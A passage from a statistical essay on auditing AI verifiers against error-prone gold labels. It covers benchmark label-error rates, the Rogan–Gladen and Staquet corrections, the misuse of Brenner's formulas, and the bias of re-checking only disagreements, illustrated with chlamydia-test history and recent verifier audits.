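If an auditor used these checkers as gold labels, a verifier with 95% recall and no false positives would have an apparent false-positive rate of about 10%. The checkers' error rate varies widely by benchmark. In WebArena, 5 of 23 labeled failures were really successes. In WorkArena, none of 24 were, although a sample that small is compatible with a rate as high as 14%. The estimate also depends on who re-checks the labels and what they can see. On the 104 attempts that all four reviewers judged, the share of verdicts they found wrong, including broken tasks, ranged from 7.7% for one model to 20.2% for one group of people. When Dong and colleagues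 withheld the screenshots, one of the models found 8 missed successes instead of 14.

For mathematics, Zhu and Kang checked 20 randomly chosen answers that an earlier dataset had marked incorrect and found that 8 were correct. When they re-checked the whole dataset, using GPT-5 Pro to list all the valid answers to each problem, they excluded 16.4%. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because if 16.4% of the answers were correct, a random sample of 20 would include eight or more correct answers only about 1% of the time. Even with the lower figure, a verifier with 95% recall would have a measured false positive rate of at least 15.6%.

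Most audits count faulty tasks instead of wrong labels. *SALUS* (2026) reports a manual review of 200 random tasks from the development set of BIRD, a benchmark in which models translate questions into database queries. The review found errors in 68 tasks (34.0%). The benchmark's maintainers issued their own corrections in November 2025 but left 47 of the 68 unchanged. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 (62%) of 600 random tasks from BIRD's training set.

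Error rates found in reviews of entire benchmarks vary just as widely. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, found that 5.6% of the 4,428 olympiad problems in Omni-MATH were impossible to solve as stated or to check against a reference answer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update to FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, addressed errors in 42% of its problems. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, used language models to re-check all 1,047 test labels of MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark of medical scores, and judged at least 27% likely to be wrong or impossible to compute. Physicians recomputed only 50 scores, chosen from those where the original and new labels differed most.

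These percentages measure how many tasks are faulty, which is different from the gold false-reject rate. A wrong reference answer makes the labels reject nearly every correct output on that task, but an ambiguous question may leave many labels right. Models may also solve faulty tasks less often than sound ones. Still, if a third of a benchmark's tasks are faulty, its gold false-reject rate is unlikely to be near the 0.07% that the running audit would need.

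For code, the evidence on wrong rejections is thin. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), software maintainers reviewed 31 patches for 27 issues in SWE-bench Verified and found one issue (3.7%) on which the automated tests had rejected valid patches. With so few issues, the 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 18%. OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of the SWE-bench Verified problems it audited had tests that reject correct solutions, but it had chosen problems that models often failed. The audited problems made up 27.6% of the benchmark, so at least 16% of all its problems have such tests. OpenAI later reviewed all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The automated pipeline flagged 200 as broken, and human annotators identified 249.

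Far more studies of code look at wrong acceptances. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) describes a sample of 216 patches that passed the available tests but differed from the reference solution. The official judge of the programming site LeetCode, which has a fuller set of hidden tests, rejected four (1.85%). The rates are higher for the larger repairs in SWE-bench Verified. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study in which 7.8% of passing patches were incorrect, and in *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests that rejected 19.78% of passing patches. People make this mistake too. Rosset and colleagues re-judged 30 web tasks that expert annotators had marked as successes in another dataset and considered 8 of them failures.

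Two of these papers call their result a false-positive rate, but they divide by the number of outputs labeled correct instead of the number of incorrect outputs. In the running audit's notation, they estimate u, which lowers apparent recall and barely changes the floor.

### Reported verifier rates against the floor

If w is the share of "incorrect" gold labels that are wrong, then under conditional independence w is at most the verifier's apparent false-positive rate divided by its recall. It equals that limit when the verifier has no real false positives and wrong labels account for the entire apparent rate. Rosset and colleagues tested their Universal Verifier and two older judges on 140 attempts labeled by in-house experts and 106 labeled by outside annotators. The last row of the table shows a language-model verifier from Gupta and Joshi's survey.

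| Verifier and audit set | Reported false-positive rate | Reported recall | Wrong "incorrect" labels that would explain it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier, 140 attempts | 1% | 68% | 1.5% |
| Universal Verifier, 106 attempts | 8% | 69% | 12% |
| WebJudge, 140 attempts | 22% | 67% | 33% |
| WebJudge, 106 attempts | 40% | 88% | 45% |
| WebVoyager judge, 140 attempts | 45% | 76% | 59% |
| WebVoyager judge, 106 attempts | 60% | 88% | 68% |
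| Language-model verifier, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 83.8% | 40% |

The measured values of w are 10.7% for agent tasks and 16.4% for mathematics. The rates above 20% are too high for label errors to explain, so the verifiers with those rates do accept many failures.

The 8% is harder to interpret. Labels as unreliable as the checkers that Dong and colleagues audited would produce 7.4 of the 8 percentage points on their own. But the outside annotators were people, and they probably erred in the other direction, by marking failures as successes. After reading the verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their judgments, nearly all from success to failure, although some of them may have just deferred to it. They agreed with one another only moderately (kappa between 0.53 and 0.57).

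If the errors are independent, the 1% false positive rate on the in-house set implies that at most about 1.5% of the failure labels there are wrong, which would be unusually low. But 1% of the failures among 140 attempts is at most about one attempt, so chance could easily have produced this result, as could a verifier and experts who overlook the same successes. Gupta and Joshi also cite a rule-based checker with no false positives on MATH-500. A rate of exactly zero requires either that no correct answers were labeled incorrect or that the checker rejected all those that were.

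Researchers can avoid the floor by creating incorrect outputs on purpose. The 2.0% false-positive rate for the reward model in Gupta and Joshi's survey was measured on answers that researchers had deliberately corrupted. If the corruption always makes the answer wrong, no correct output is labeled "incorrect", and w is zero. But the result then applies to artificial mistakes, which may be easier to catch than a model's own.

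## Corrections when the gold-label error rates are known

An auditor who knows how often the gold labels are wrong can recover the true audit table from the distorted one. Only three of the table's four counts are independent, because the auditor fixes the total in advance. They depend on five unknowns: the share of correct outputs π, the verifier's recall R and false-positive rate F, the gold false-reject rate a and the gold false-accept rate b. Walter and Irwig count parameters this way for any pair of fallible tests and conclude that at least two of the five must come from outside information. If the auditor supplies a and b, and the errors are conditionally independent, the other three are *identified*, meaning that unlimited data would determine a single value for each.

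### Recovering the share of correct outputs

The simplest correction ignores the verifier altogether. It starts from the share of outputs that the gold labels mark as correct, g = π(1 − a) + (1 − π)b. Collecting the terms in π gives g = b + π(1 − a − b), and therefore

π = (g − b) / (1 − a − b)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen (1978) proposed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* for medical screening, where the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. In the running audit it gives (0.596 − 0.02) / 0.96 = 0.6, the true share. When the gold error rates are known, the standard error is √[g(1 − g)/N] / (1 − a − b), so for 10,000 outputs the 95% interval runs from 59% to 61%.

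The estimator corrects a prevalence and nothing else. It uses only the bottom row of the audit table, so it would return 60% whichever verifier the developer was auditing. Putting the corrected totals under the old counts doesn't help either. Recall would become 5,586.8 / 6,000, or 93.1%, which is further from the true 95% than the uncorrected 93.7%, and the false-positive rate would stay at 3.8%. (The same formula can turn a judge's acceptance rate into a model's pass rate, as Choi and colleagues use it, but only once the judge's own error rates are known.)

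### Recovering recall and the false-positive rate

To correct the verifier's rates, the auditor has to correct the accepted outputs as well as the totals. Suppose that C of the V accepted outputs are truly correct and I are incorrect. Under conditional independence the labels err on accepted outputs at the same rates as on all others, so

accepted and labeled correct = (1 − a)C + bI

accepted and labeled incorrect = aC + (1 − b)I

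These are two linear equations in two unknowns. Replacing C with V − I in the second equation turns its right-hand side into aV + (1 − a − b)I. The auditor therefore subtracts aV from the count and divides by 1 − a − b to get I. The first equation gives C in the same way, with bV in place of aV. The column totals follow the same rule, with all N outputs in place of V:

| | Count by gold label | Subtract | Divide by 0.96 |
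|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, correct | 5,586.8 | 0.02 × 5,740 = 114.8 | 5,700 |
| Accepted, incorrect | 153.2 | 0.02 × 5,740 = 114.8 | 40 |
| All correct | 5,960 | 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 | 6,000 |
| All incorrect | 4,040 | 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 | 4,000 |

Recall is 5,700 / 6,000 = 95% and the false-positive rate is 40 / 4,000 = 1%, as they should be.

Because the division by 0.96 cancels in each ratio, the two corrected rates can be written as

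F = (accepted and labeled incorrect − aV) / (all labeled incorrect − aN)

R = (accepted and labeled correct − bV) / (all labeled correct − bN)

The corrected false-positive rate depends only on the gold false-reject rate, and corrected recall depends only on the gold false-accept rate. An auditor who cares mainly about false positives can therefore focus entirely on measuring how often the gold labels reject correct outputs.

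Corrected precision is C / V, which works out as

P = (apparent precision − b) / (1 − a − b) = (0.9733 − 0.02) / 0.96 = 99.3%

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator applied to the accepted outputs alone, and it needs both gold rates.

Gart and Buck published a version of this correction in terms of proportions in their 1966 companion paper. Staquet, Rozencweig and colleagues (1981) gave an algebraically equivalent version in terms of counts. Others have derived it independently. Sherwin (2022) derived it again in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* because the earlier papers left out too many steps for him to check their derivations, and his equations matched both versions.

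### Brenner's formulas and the 2021 comparison

Medical researchers have also used a set of formulas that the epidemiologist Hermann Brenner published in 1996. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, treat them as a rival correction and give the one for recall as

[g(1 − a) × apparent recall + (1 − g)b × apparent false-positive rate] / [g(1 − a) + (1 − g)b]

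This formula has the same form as the equation that turns true rates into apparent ones, but it uses apparent rates in place of the true ones, so it distorts the figures a second time. In the running audit it lowers recall from 93.7% to 92.5%, and its companion formula raises the false-positive rate from 3.8% to 6.4%. Sherwin believes that the 2021 study misread Brenner, whose equations predict apparent rates from true ones and were never solved for the true rates. The arithmetic supports him, at least for the formulas as the study applied them. Brenner also proposed a pair of formulas for positively correlated errors, which the study did not test.

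The study compared these formulas with the Staquet correction and with no correction at all. It drew 200 simulated samples at each of a range of sizes from 50 to 1,000 patients, 30% of them diseased, with errors conditionally independent. There were three scenarios:

| Scenario | New test: sensitivity, specificity | Reference: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Reference better | 80%, 70% | 90%, 90% |
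| New test better | 90%, 90% | 80%, 70% |
| Equal | 90%, 90% | 90%, 90% |

The Staquet estimates were close to the truth in all three scenarios, although the study recommends more than 200 patients when the new test is the better one. Sensitivity was more than 10 points too low in every scenario, both uncorrected and after applying the Brenner formulas. For specificity, the uncorrected bias was below 5 points in two scenarios and between 5 and 10 in the third, whereas the Brenner estimates were off by more than 10 points in two of the three. Applying the Brenner formulas was worse than making no correction, as one would expect if they repeat the distortion.

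The choice of correction can matter in practice. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues re-analysed a study of anal cytology in 261 patients with HIV. The reference was biopsy, with an assumed sensitivity of 74% and specificity of 91%. The cytology's apparent sensitivity was 65%, which the Staquet correction raised to 89% and the Brenner formulas lowered to 50%.

### What the correction assumes

The inversion is exact only if four premises hold. The auditor must know the gold error rates, the verifier and the gold labels must err independently given true correctness, the gold error rates must be the same in the audit as in the data used to estimate them, and the gold labels must carry some information about correctness.

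The easiest condition to check is that 1 − a − b, the labels' Youden's J, is not zero, because the formula divides by it. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that the estimator still works when this term is negative, since labels that are reliably wrong are also informative. The main difficulty is a value near zero, because dividing by it magnifies random fluctuations in the counts.

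Independence matters because the correction subtracts a fixed 2% of the accepted outputs as label errors. If the verifier tends to reject the same correct outputs as the labels, fewer of the accepted outputs are mislabeled and the auditor subtracts too much. Suppose the verifier and the labels were both wrong on 40 outputs instead of the 6.8 expected by chance. The table would show 120 accepted outputs labeled incorrect, and the corrected false-positive rate would be (120 − 114.8) / 3,840, or 0.14%. In the 2021 simulations with correlated errors, every correction performed poorly.

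The assumption that gold-label error rates measured on one set of outputs also hold for another often goes untested. For example, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, used a model to decide which of 65,704 pairs of items from different reviews were similar, then applied the Rogan–Gladen formula to the result. The error rates came from 164 hand-checked pairs chosen around the AI reviews, none of which came from two human reviews. The study acknowledges that applying these rates to pairs from two human reviews is plausible but untested.

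Dobi and colleagues describe how error rates can fail to transfer between samples even within one collection. If a labeler errs more often on widely seen or risky content, error rates from a convenience sample will not match those in the weighted sample that produces the estimate, and the correction will be inaccurate. A verifier auditor faces the same problem if the gold-label error rates were measured on easy prompts and the audit covers hard ones. If both error rates vary with a known feature, such as difficulty, the auditor can group items by that feature, correct each group's counts separately, and add up the results. Edwards and colleagues recommend this for estimating prevalence, and it also works for the cells of the audit table.

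### How accurately the auditor must know the gold rates

The next table shows what happens in the running audit when the auditor assumes the wrong gold false-reject rate and keeps the gold false-accept rate at its true 2%:

| Assumed gold false-reject rate | Corrected false-positive rate | Corrected precision | Corrected share of correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.8% | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| 1.5% | 1.7% | 98.8% | 59.7% |
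| 2% (true) | 1.0% | 99.3% | 60.0% |
| 2.5% | 0.3% | 99.8% | 60.3% |
| 2.7% | −0.05% | 100.03% | 60.4% |

An error of half a percentage point in the assumed gold-label error rate can make the verifier's corrected false-positive rate 70% too high or nearly four times too low. The same error barely changes the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the share of correct outputs, so a plausible value for that estimate is not evidence that the corrected false-positive rate is right.

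Near the true value of a, each increase of 0.1 percentage points in a lowers the corrected false-positive rate by about 0.15 points. In general, the rate falls by [π / (1 − π)] × J / (1 − a − b) times the increase in a, where J is the verifier's true Youden's J. This factor grows with π, the share of correct outputs, so the correction becomes more sensitive to errors in a as a model improves. If 80% of the outputs were correct, the same increase in a would lower the corrected rate by 0.39 points.

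Estimating a rate this precisely takes a lot of checking. Suppose the 2% figure comes from 1,000 outputs known to be correct, 20 of which were labeled incorrect. A 95% interval for the gold false-reject rate then runs from 1.3% to 3.1%, and over that range the corrected false-positive rate falls from 2.0% to below zero. Corrected recall is much less sensitive, staying between 93.7% and 97.1% for any assumed gold false-accept rate between 0% and 5%.

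A small validation sample can make a corrected estimate imprecise, as in an HIV survey that Edwards and colleagues re-analysed. Of 225 pregnant participants, 12 (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid test. Correcting for test errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a 95% interval from 0% to 9.7%. The test's specificity came from a separate study with only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. By the published variance formula, that small sample accounts for about four fifths of the uncertainty.

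Even with exact gold rates, some uncertainty remains from the audit sample itself. In an audit of 10,000 outputs, the auditor subtracts 114.8 expected label errors from about 153 apparent false positives and attributes the remaining 38 to the verifier. Chance alone moves that remainder by about 12 in either direction (one standard deviation), so the 95% interval for the false-positive rate is

(38.4 ± 1.96 × 12) / 3,840, or roughly 0.4% to 1.6%

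With perfect labels, the same 10,000 outputs would give an interval of 0.7% to 1.3%. The auditor would need about four times as many outputs to get an equally narrow interval with the 2% gold error rates.

### Impossible estimates

The corrected false-positive rate falls below zero when the assumed gold false-reject rate exceeds the share of accepted outputs labeled incorrect, here 153.2 / 5,740, or 2.67%. If the errors are independent, at least the assumed fraction of accepted outputs would be labeled incorrect even if all of them were correct. An assumed rate of 2.7% therefore contradicts the table. By the same argument, corrected recall exceeds 100% when the assumed gold false-accept rate is above 373.2 / 4,260, or 8.8%.

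Edwards and colleagues recommend using such contradictions to narrow the range of error rates worth considering, and leaving incompatible values out of any sensitivity analysis. The accepted row is particularly useful for this because it rules out gold false-reject rates above about 2.7%, subject to sampling error, whereas the overall share of outputs with a gold label of "correct" rules out only rates above 40.4%.

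An impossible estimate is likely due to chance, gold rates that are wrong for this audit, or errors that the verifier and the labels share. The size of the audit helps to separate chance from the other two. With the correct gold rates and independent errors, an audit of 1,000 outputs like those in the running example would give a negative false-positive rate about 16% of the time. For 10,000 outputs the probability is below one in a thousand, so a clearly negative result means that the gold rates are wrong or the errors aren't independent. The estimate alone isn't enough to tell which. An assumed rate of 2.7% produces a negative estimate, but so does the correct rate of 2% if the verifier and the labels share more than 45 errors.

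Umemneku Chikere and colleagues counted how many of their 200 simulated samples gave an impossible sensitivity or specificity when the errors were independent and the reference's rates were exactly right:

| Sample size | 10% diseased | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 85% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64 | 33 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 42 | 57 |
| 100 | 49 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 18 | 53 |
| 300 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 46 |
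| 1,000 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

When only 1% of the simulated patients had the disease, the average corrected sensitivity was about five trillion, presumably because the denominator was almost zero in some samples. The study recommends other methods when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of patients are diseased. Staying between those limits does not make the correction safe for verifiers, because the simulated tests had false-positive rates of 10% to 30%, well above zero. If a verifier's false-positive rate is 1%, the estimate of that rate from 1,000 outputs can easily be negative, even when 60% of the outputs are correct.

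Statisticians usually truncate an impossible estimate, replacing it with the nearest possible value. Rosin, Cole and colleagues (2021) do this in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* for surveys of COVID-19 antibodies. One of the surveys found fewer positive tests than the test's false-positive rate alone would produce. They note that impossible values disappear as the samples grow, provided the test is better than chance. Truncation is a reasonable convention for a small sample with well-measured error rates, because prevalence cannot be negative.

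In a verifier audit, truncation can make a sign of a wrong assumed rate look like a good result. The auditor who assumed 2.7% would report a false-positive rate of 0%, with a truncated 95% interval of 0% to 0.6%, for a verifier that accepts 40 incorrect outputs. A reader couldn't tell that the assumed rate didn't fit the data. Truncation also biases the estimates upward, because it removes the low ones and keeps the high ones. Over many audits of 1,000 outputs, a verifier with no false positives would have an average truncated rate of about 0.35%.

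In an example from *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated judge of AI agents that handle transactions flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. The Rogan–Gladen estimate for this batch is zero if the judge's specificity is perfect and negative if it is not. Truncating negative estimates to zero would therefore give an estimate of zero defects in both cases. The study concludes that a judge rate of 0% does not bound the true defect rate without independent human data.

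Rounding can also hide the problem. In one of Sherwin's worked examples, with a reference sensitivity of 75% and specificity of 90%, the corrected specificity appears as 1.00. His formula gives 1.015, which implies a false-positive rate of −1.5%.

A corrected rate can be invalid even when it lies between 0 and 1. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues re-analysed a dental study in which the reference was a visual inspection with an assumed sensitivity of 79.6%. The inspection found early decay in 92% of the teeth, but with that sensitivity it would have found decay in only about 80% even if every tooth had been decayed. The estimated prevalence was 120%. The corrected specificity of a laser device was still within the possible range, at 4% compared with an apparent 81%, because the numerator and denominator were both negative. An auditor should therefore check all four corrected counts before truncating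 anything, since a single negative count shows that the assumptions are inconsistent with the table, even when the final rate looks possible.

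## Re-checking only the disagreements

An auditor who doesn't know the gold labels' error rates can try to correct the labels. Re-labeling all 10,000 outputs would be expensive, so the auditor gets a third judgement only on those where the verifier and the gold label differ, replaces the gold label with it, and recomputes the verifier's rates. This method is called *discrepant analysis* or *discrepant resolution*, and medical reviewers typically advise against it.

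Re-checking only the disagreements can improve the verifier's measured rates but never worsen them. Suppose the verifier accepts an output labeled "incorrect". If the third judge upholds the label, nothing changes. If the judge overturns it, an apparent false positive becomes a correct acceptance, which raises measured recall and lowers the measured false-positive rate. Overturning a "correct" label on a rejected output has the same two effects. This holds however inaccurate the third judge is. In the running audit, a judge who settled the disagreements by tossing a coin would raise measured recall from 93.7% to 96.8%, above the true 95%, and lower the measured false-positive rate from 3.8% to 1.8%.

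### The dispute over chlamydia tests

Discrepant analysis became controversial in the 1990s, when laboratories were replacing bacterial culture as the test for chlamydia. Culture misses many infections. The new nucleic acid amplification tests, which copy and detect the bacterium's genetic material, could find some of them, but each of these counted as a false positive when the results were compared with culture. Researchers therefore often ran a third test on the samples where the two tests disagreed and used its result to settle the disagreement (Rönn, Mc Grath-Lone and colleagues, 2019, *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)*).

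Re-checking only the disagreements can correct the false-positive rate but bias the sensitivity. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 women have chlamydia. Culture detects 70 of the infections and the new test detects 90, their misses are independent, and neither test ever gives a false positive. The new test therefore finds 27 of the 30 infections that culture missed. Judged against culture alone, it has a false-positive rate of 27 / 930, or 2.9%, which a perfect third test correctly lowers to zero. But its sensitivity against culture was already correct, at 63 / 70 or 90%. Re-testing raises this to 90 / 97, or 92.8%, because the three infected women whom both tests missed never get a third test.

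Alula Hadgu, a statistician at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, criticised the method in *The Lancet* in 1996. He objected that the new test's results help decide which samples are re-tested, which biases the outcome in the new test's favour. The third test was also often closely related to the new one. Rönn and colleagues list a 1998 study of an amplification test that settled some disagreements using another version of the same technique, which targeted a different stretch of genetic material. The problem persisted after the chlamydia dispute. Four of the ten studies in the meta-analysis *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* re-tested their disagreements using confirmatory tests that were not independent enough of the tests being compared.

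William Miller published a longer analysis in 1998, subtitled "when two wrongs don't make a right". He examined how the bias varies with the prevalence of the infection and with dependence between the tests' errors.

The defence was mainly that culture was known to be a poor reference and nobody wanted to run several tests on every sample. Uninfected patients also greatly outnumbered infected ones, so the remaining bias in specificity was usually small. The example above partly supports this argument, because the re-test removes an error of 2.9 points from the false-positive rate but adds an error of 2.8 points to sensitivity. Whether the re-test is worthwhile depends on which of the two figures the evaluator needs.

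Chlamydia researchers later turned to "patient infection status", which combines several tests from several body sites and counts a patient as infected if enough of them are positive. Rönn and colleagues note that critics have raised a similar objection, because the test under evaluation may help define the status. They judged the risk of bias from the definition to be high in eight of the nine studies they reviewed, and six of the nine still re-tested discordant results.

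Regulators mostly sided with the critics. FDA held a meeting on the resolution of discrepant results and released draft guidance in March 2003. According to *IVD Study Designs Warrant Consultation With CDRH Staff*, a trade report in The Gray Sheet, FDA concluded in a draft that discrepant resolution alone was inadequate for estimating a new test's value against an imperfect standard. FDA's final guidance has a chapter on statistically inappropriate practices and an appendix with a worked example of discrepant resolution and its problems.

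A manufacturer can still investigate disagreements and report what it finds. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* describes extra tests on discordant samples, but its performance figures and the FDA-cleared labelling both use the original results.

Other studies still recalculate accuracy after re-checking only the disagreements. *Development and Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Test in a Low-Resource Setting* (Dean, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2021) compared a rapid chlamydia test with a commercial one on 353 samples. The two tests disagreed on seven samples, and only those seven got a third test. The third test agreed with the rapid test on one of them, and the reported sensitivity was 59 / 63, or 93.7%. That figure depends on the 288 samples that were negative on both tests. If both tests had missed the infection in just five of those, the rapid test's sensitivity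 would be 59 / 68, or 87%.

### Two versions of the running audit

When errors are independent, discrepant analysis works well on the running audit. The verifier and the gold labels disagree on about 526 outputs, of which the verifier accepts 153.2 and rejects 373.2. A perfect third judge overturns 114 labels in the first group and 79.2 in the second. That leaves 39.2 apparent false positives among the 4,005.2 outputs with the final label "incorrect", a false-positive rate of 0.98% compared with the true rate of 1%. Estimated recall is 95.1%. The re-check misses only the 6.8 outputs on which the verifier and the label are both wrong.

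The third judge doesn't have to be perfect either. If the judge were wrong on 2% of outputs, as the gold labels are, the estimated false-positive rate would still be 1.0%, provided that the judge's errors were independent of those in the verifier and the gold labels. The auditor re-checks only about 5% of the outputs and removes nearly all of the distortion.

Now suppose the verifier also accepts all 80 of the incorrect outputs that the gold labels wrongly accept, perhaps because both rely on the same faulty answer key. The verifier still accepts 1% of the other 3,920 incorrect outputs, so its true false-positive rate is (80 + 39.2) / 4,000, or 3.0%. Re-checking only the disagreements misses the 80 shared errors, because the verifier and the gold labels agree on them, and they are still counted as correct acceptances.

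| | Independent errors | Verifier shares the 80 wrong acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| True false-positive rate | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Apparent rate before the re-check | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Outputs re-checked | 526 | 447 |
| Gold labels overturned | 193 | 114 |
| Wrong gold labels that remain | 7 | 86 |
| Reported rate after the re-check | 1.0% | 1.0% |

In the second version, the re-check makes the estimate worse, moving it from 3.8% to 1.0% when the true value is 3.0%. Reported precision is 99.3%, but true precision is 98.0%.

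The correction for known gold-label error rates also fails here, because it assumes independent errors. Even with the exact rate of 2%, it returns 0.96%. An auditor who applied both methods might take their agreement as confirmation, although both miss the same 80 outputs.

The re-check gives only an ambiguous sign of shared errors. With independent errors, the third judge finds that 79 of the 373 rejected outputs labeled "correct" are really incorrect. With shared errors, all 294 such outputs are really correct. That second result could mean that the verifier accepts every bad output the gold labels pass, or that the labels never pass a bad output. To tell which, an auditor would have to re-check at least a sample of the outputs that the verifier and the labels both accept.

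### Audits that re-checked every label

A few recent audits of AI verifiers did re-check the agreements. *FYAN* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge that decides whether a statement written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, faithfully represents the original text. Experts had labeled half of the 300 test statements consistent with the text and half inconsistent. The judge rejected 39 of the 150 labeled consistent.

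Zhao and colleagues then had another model classify all 300 statements without seeing the expert labels or either judge's verdicts, and they confirmed each final class themselves. They changed 56 labels, all from consistent to inconsistent. Of the 39 apparent false alarms, 29 were justified rejections and 10 were real mistakes by the judge. The other 27 changed labels were on statements that both the judge and the experts had accepted.

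Re-checking only the disagreements would have missed those 27. The counts let us calculate the results of such a re-check for both Fyan's judge and a simpler one that used the same model in a single call. Here a false positive is an inconsistent statement that the judge accepts.

| | Original labels | Re-checking each judge's disagreements | Re-checking all 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fyan, false-positive rate | 12.7% | 10.6% | 22.3% |
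| Single-call judge, false-positive rate | 18.0% | 17.1% | 36.4% |
| Fyan, accuracy | 80.7% | 90.3% | 81.3% |
| Single-call judge, accuracy | 88.3% | 91.0% | 75.0% |

For both judges, re-checking only the disagreements lowers the false-positive rate when it should go up. It also leaves the single-call judge slightly ahead on accuracy, whereas the full re-check puts it six points behind.

A stricter criterion accounts for much of the size of these changes. Zhao and colleagues accept a formal statement only if it restates the text, apart from conversions that a reader sees at a glance. Of the 56 statements with changed labels, 36 are equivalent to the text, but showing this takes an argument. Another 12 depend on a reading or assumption that the text leaves out, and the other eight are not equivalent to it. The experts may therefore have made fewer than 56 errors by their own standard. Fyan's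 rules also encode the new criterion, although the single-call judge's instructions state it too. Under that criterion, the full re-check supports estimates of recall and the false-positive rate on these statements, while re-checking only the disagreements does not.

In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) also had people judge every case in their audit. In their tasks, a model must write a program that reproduces the behaviour of existing scientific software, and the verifier compares the two programs' outputs. From each of 100 tasks, they took one output that should pass and one they had altered so that it should fail. Two annotators judged the 200 cases blind, agreeing on 96% before adjudication. Against the final human labels, the verifier wrongly accepted 2 of 100 invalid outputs and wrongly rejected 2 of 100 valid ones.

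The annotators also reviewed the cases where the verifier gave the expected answer, so they could catch errors that the verifier and the original labels shared. Their labels contradicted four of the 200 original ones. The audit is limited mainly by its small size, which gives the 2% false-positive rate a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 7.0%, and by its use of constructed alterations, which may differ from the mistakes that models make.

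The verifier's precision also depends on the half-and-half split of these cases, on which 98% of the accepted outputs are valid. On the full set of tasks, Qwen3.8-Max passes the verifier on only 22.8% of its first attempts. If the verifier's false-accept and false-reject rates were the same for those attempts, about 7% of the passes would be wrong.

### Audits that re-checked only disagreements

Most audits cover only cases where something seems wrong. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier for agents that operate computers. The verifier inspects screenshots, files and application data before deciding whether the agent completed its task, and it can abstain. On 814 recorded attempts from three benchmarks, its verdict contradicted the benchmark's label 81 times.

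A model from a different family then judged the 81 attempts without seeing the verdict or the label. It supported VeriCUA on 51 and the benchmark on 20, and left 10 undecided. Under the same rules, a second model supported VeriCUA on 34 of the 51 attempts it decided. These results are good evidence that the benchmarks contain wrong labels, and the 81 flags are a sensible place to start correcting them. But the other 733 labels were not checked, including those on attempts where VeriCUA abstained.

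Sun and colleagues also ran their verifier, VeriCUA, on live machines. On 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use, it accepted 28 attempts that the official checker had rejected, an apparent false-positive rate of 13.9%. The official checker was wrong in about 18 of the 28 cases, and correcting those labels would reduce the rate to roughly 10 / 183, or 5.5%. Label errors therefore account for much of the 13.9%. But like the repaired rate in the running audit, the 5.5% could be too low, because the checker and VeriCUA may both have passed some attempts that actually failed.

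In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) re-checked every disagreement of one kind. Zhang trained small models on short Python problems from a collection called MBPP and rewarded programs that passed the original tests, about three per problem. An extended collection adds about 105 tests per problem. In the first model's training runs, 2,821 programs passed the original tests but failed the extended ones.

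If the extended tests were perfect gold labels, all 2,821 would be false positives. Zhang classified each one using written rules that a human adjudicator had approved, and found that 1,342 (47.57%) were truly wrong. The others included correct programs that a faulty test rejected, failures on inputs that the problem did not allow, and programs that ran out of time. Two other model families gave shares of 45.37% and 62.78%.

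The 95% interval for this figure is 36.4% to 60.5%, because many of the programs answer the same few problems. Treating the programs as independent would give an interval that is too narrow, roughly 46% to 49%. The share also depended on the rules for excusing programs. Each new rule could only lower it, and it fell from 68.84% under the first approved version to 59.91% and then 47.57% as later versions excused more programs.

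Zhang's audit shows that the original tests rewarded many incorrect programs and that relying on the extended tests would overstate how many. It doesn't give the original tests' false-positive rate. Calculating that rate would also require checking the programs that passed both sets of tests, since any wrong ones are shared errors, and counting the wrong programs that the original tests rejected.

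### The share of flagged labels that are wrong

In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and flagged 1,140 questions on which a majority of models disagreed with the answer key. An automated checker with web search examined 998 of them. It confirmed 238 label errors (23.8%), found the key correct on 653 questions and left 107 unresolved. Berriche and colleagues warn that 23.8% is the precision of the flagging, not the error rate of the benchmarks' labels.

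The two differ because a wrong label is much more likely than a right one to cause a disagreement. In the running audit with independent errors, the verifier contradicts 193 of the 200 wrong gold labels but only 333 of the 9,800 right ones. So 37% of the flagged labels are wrong, compared with 2% of all labels.

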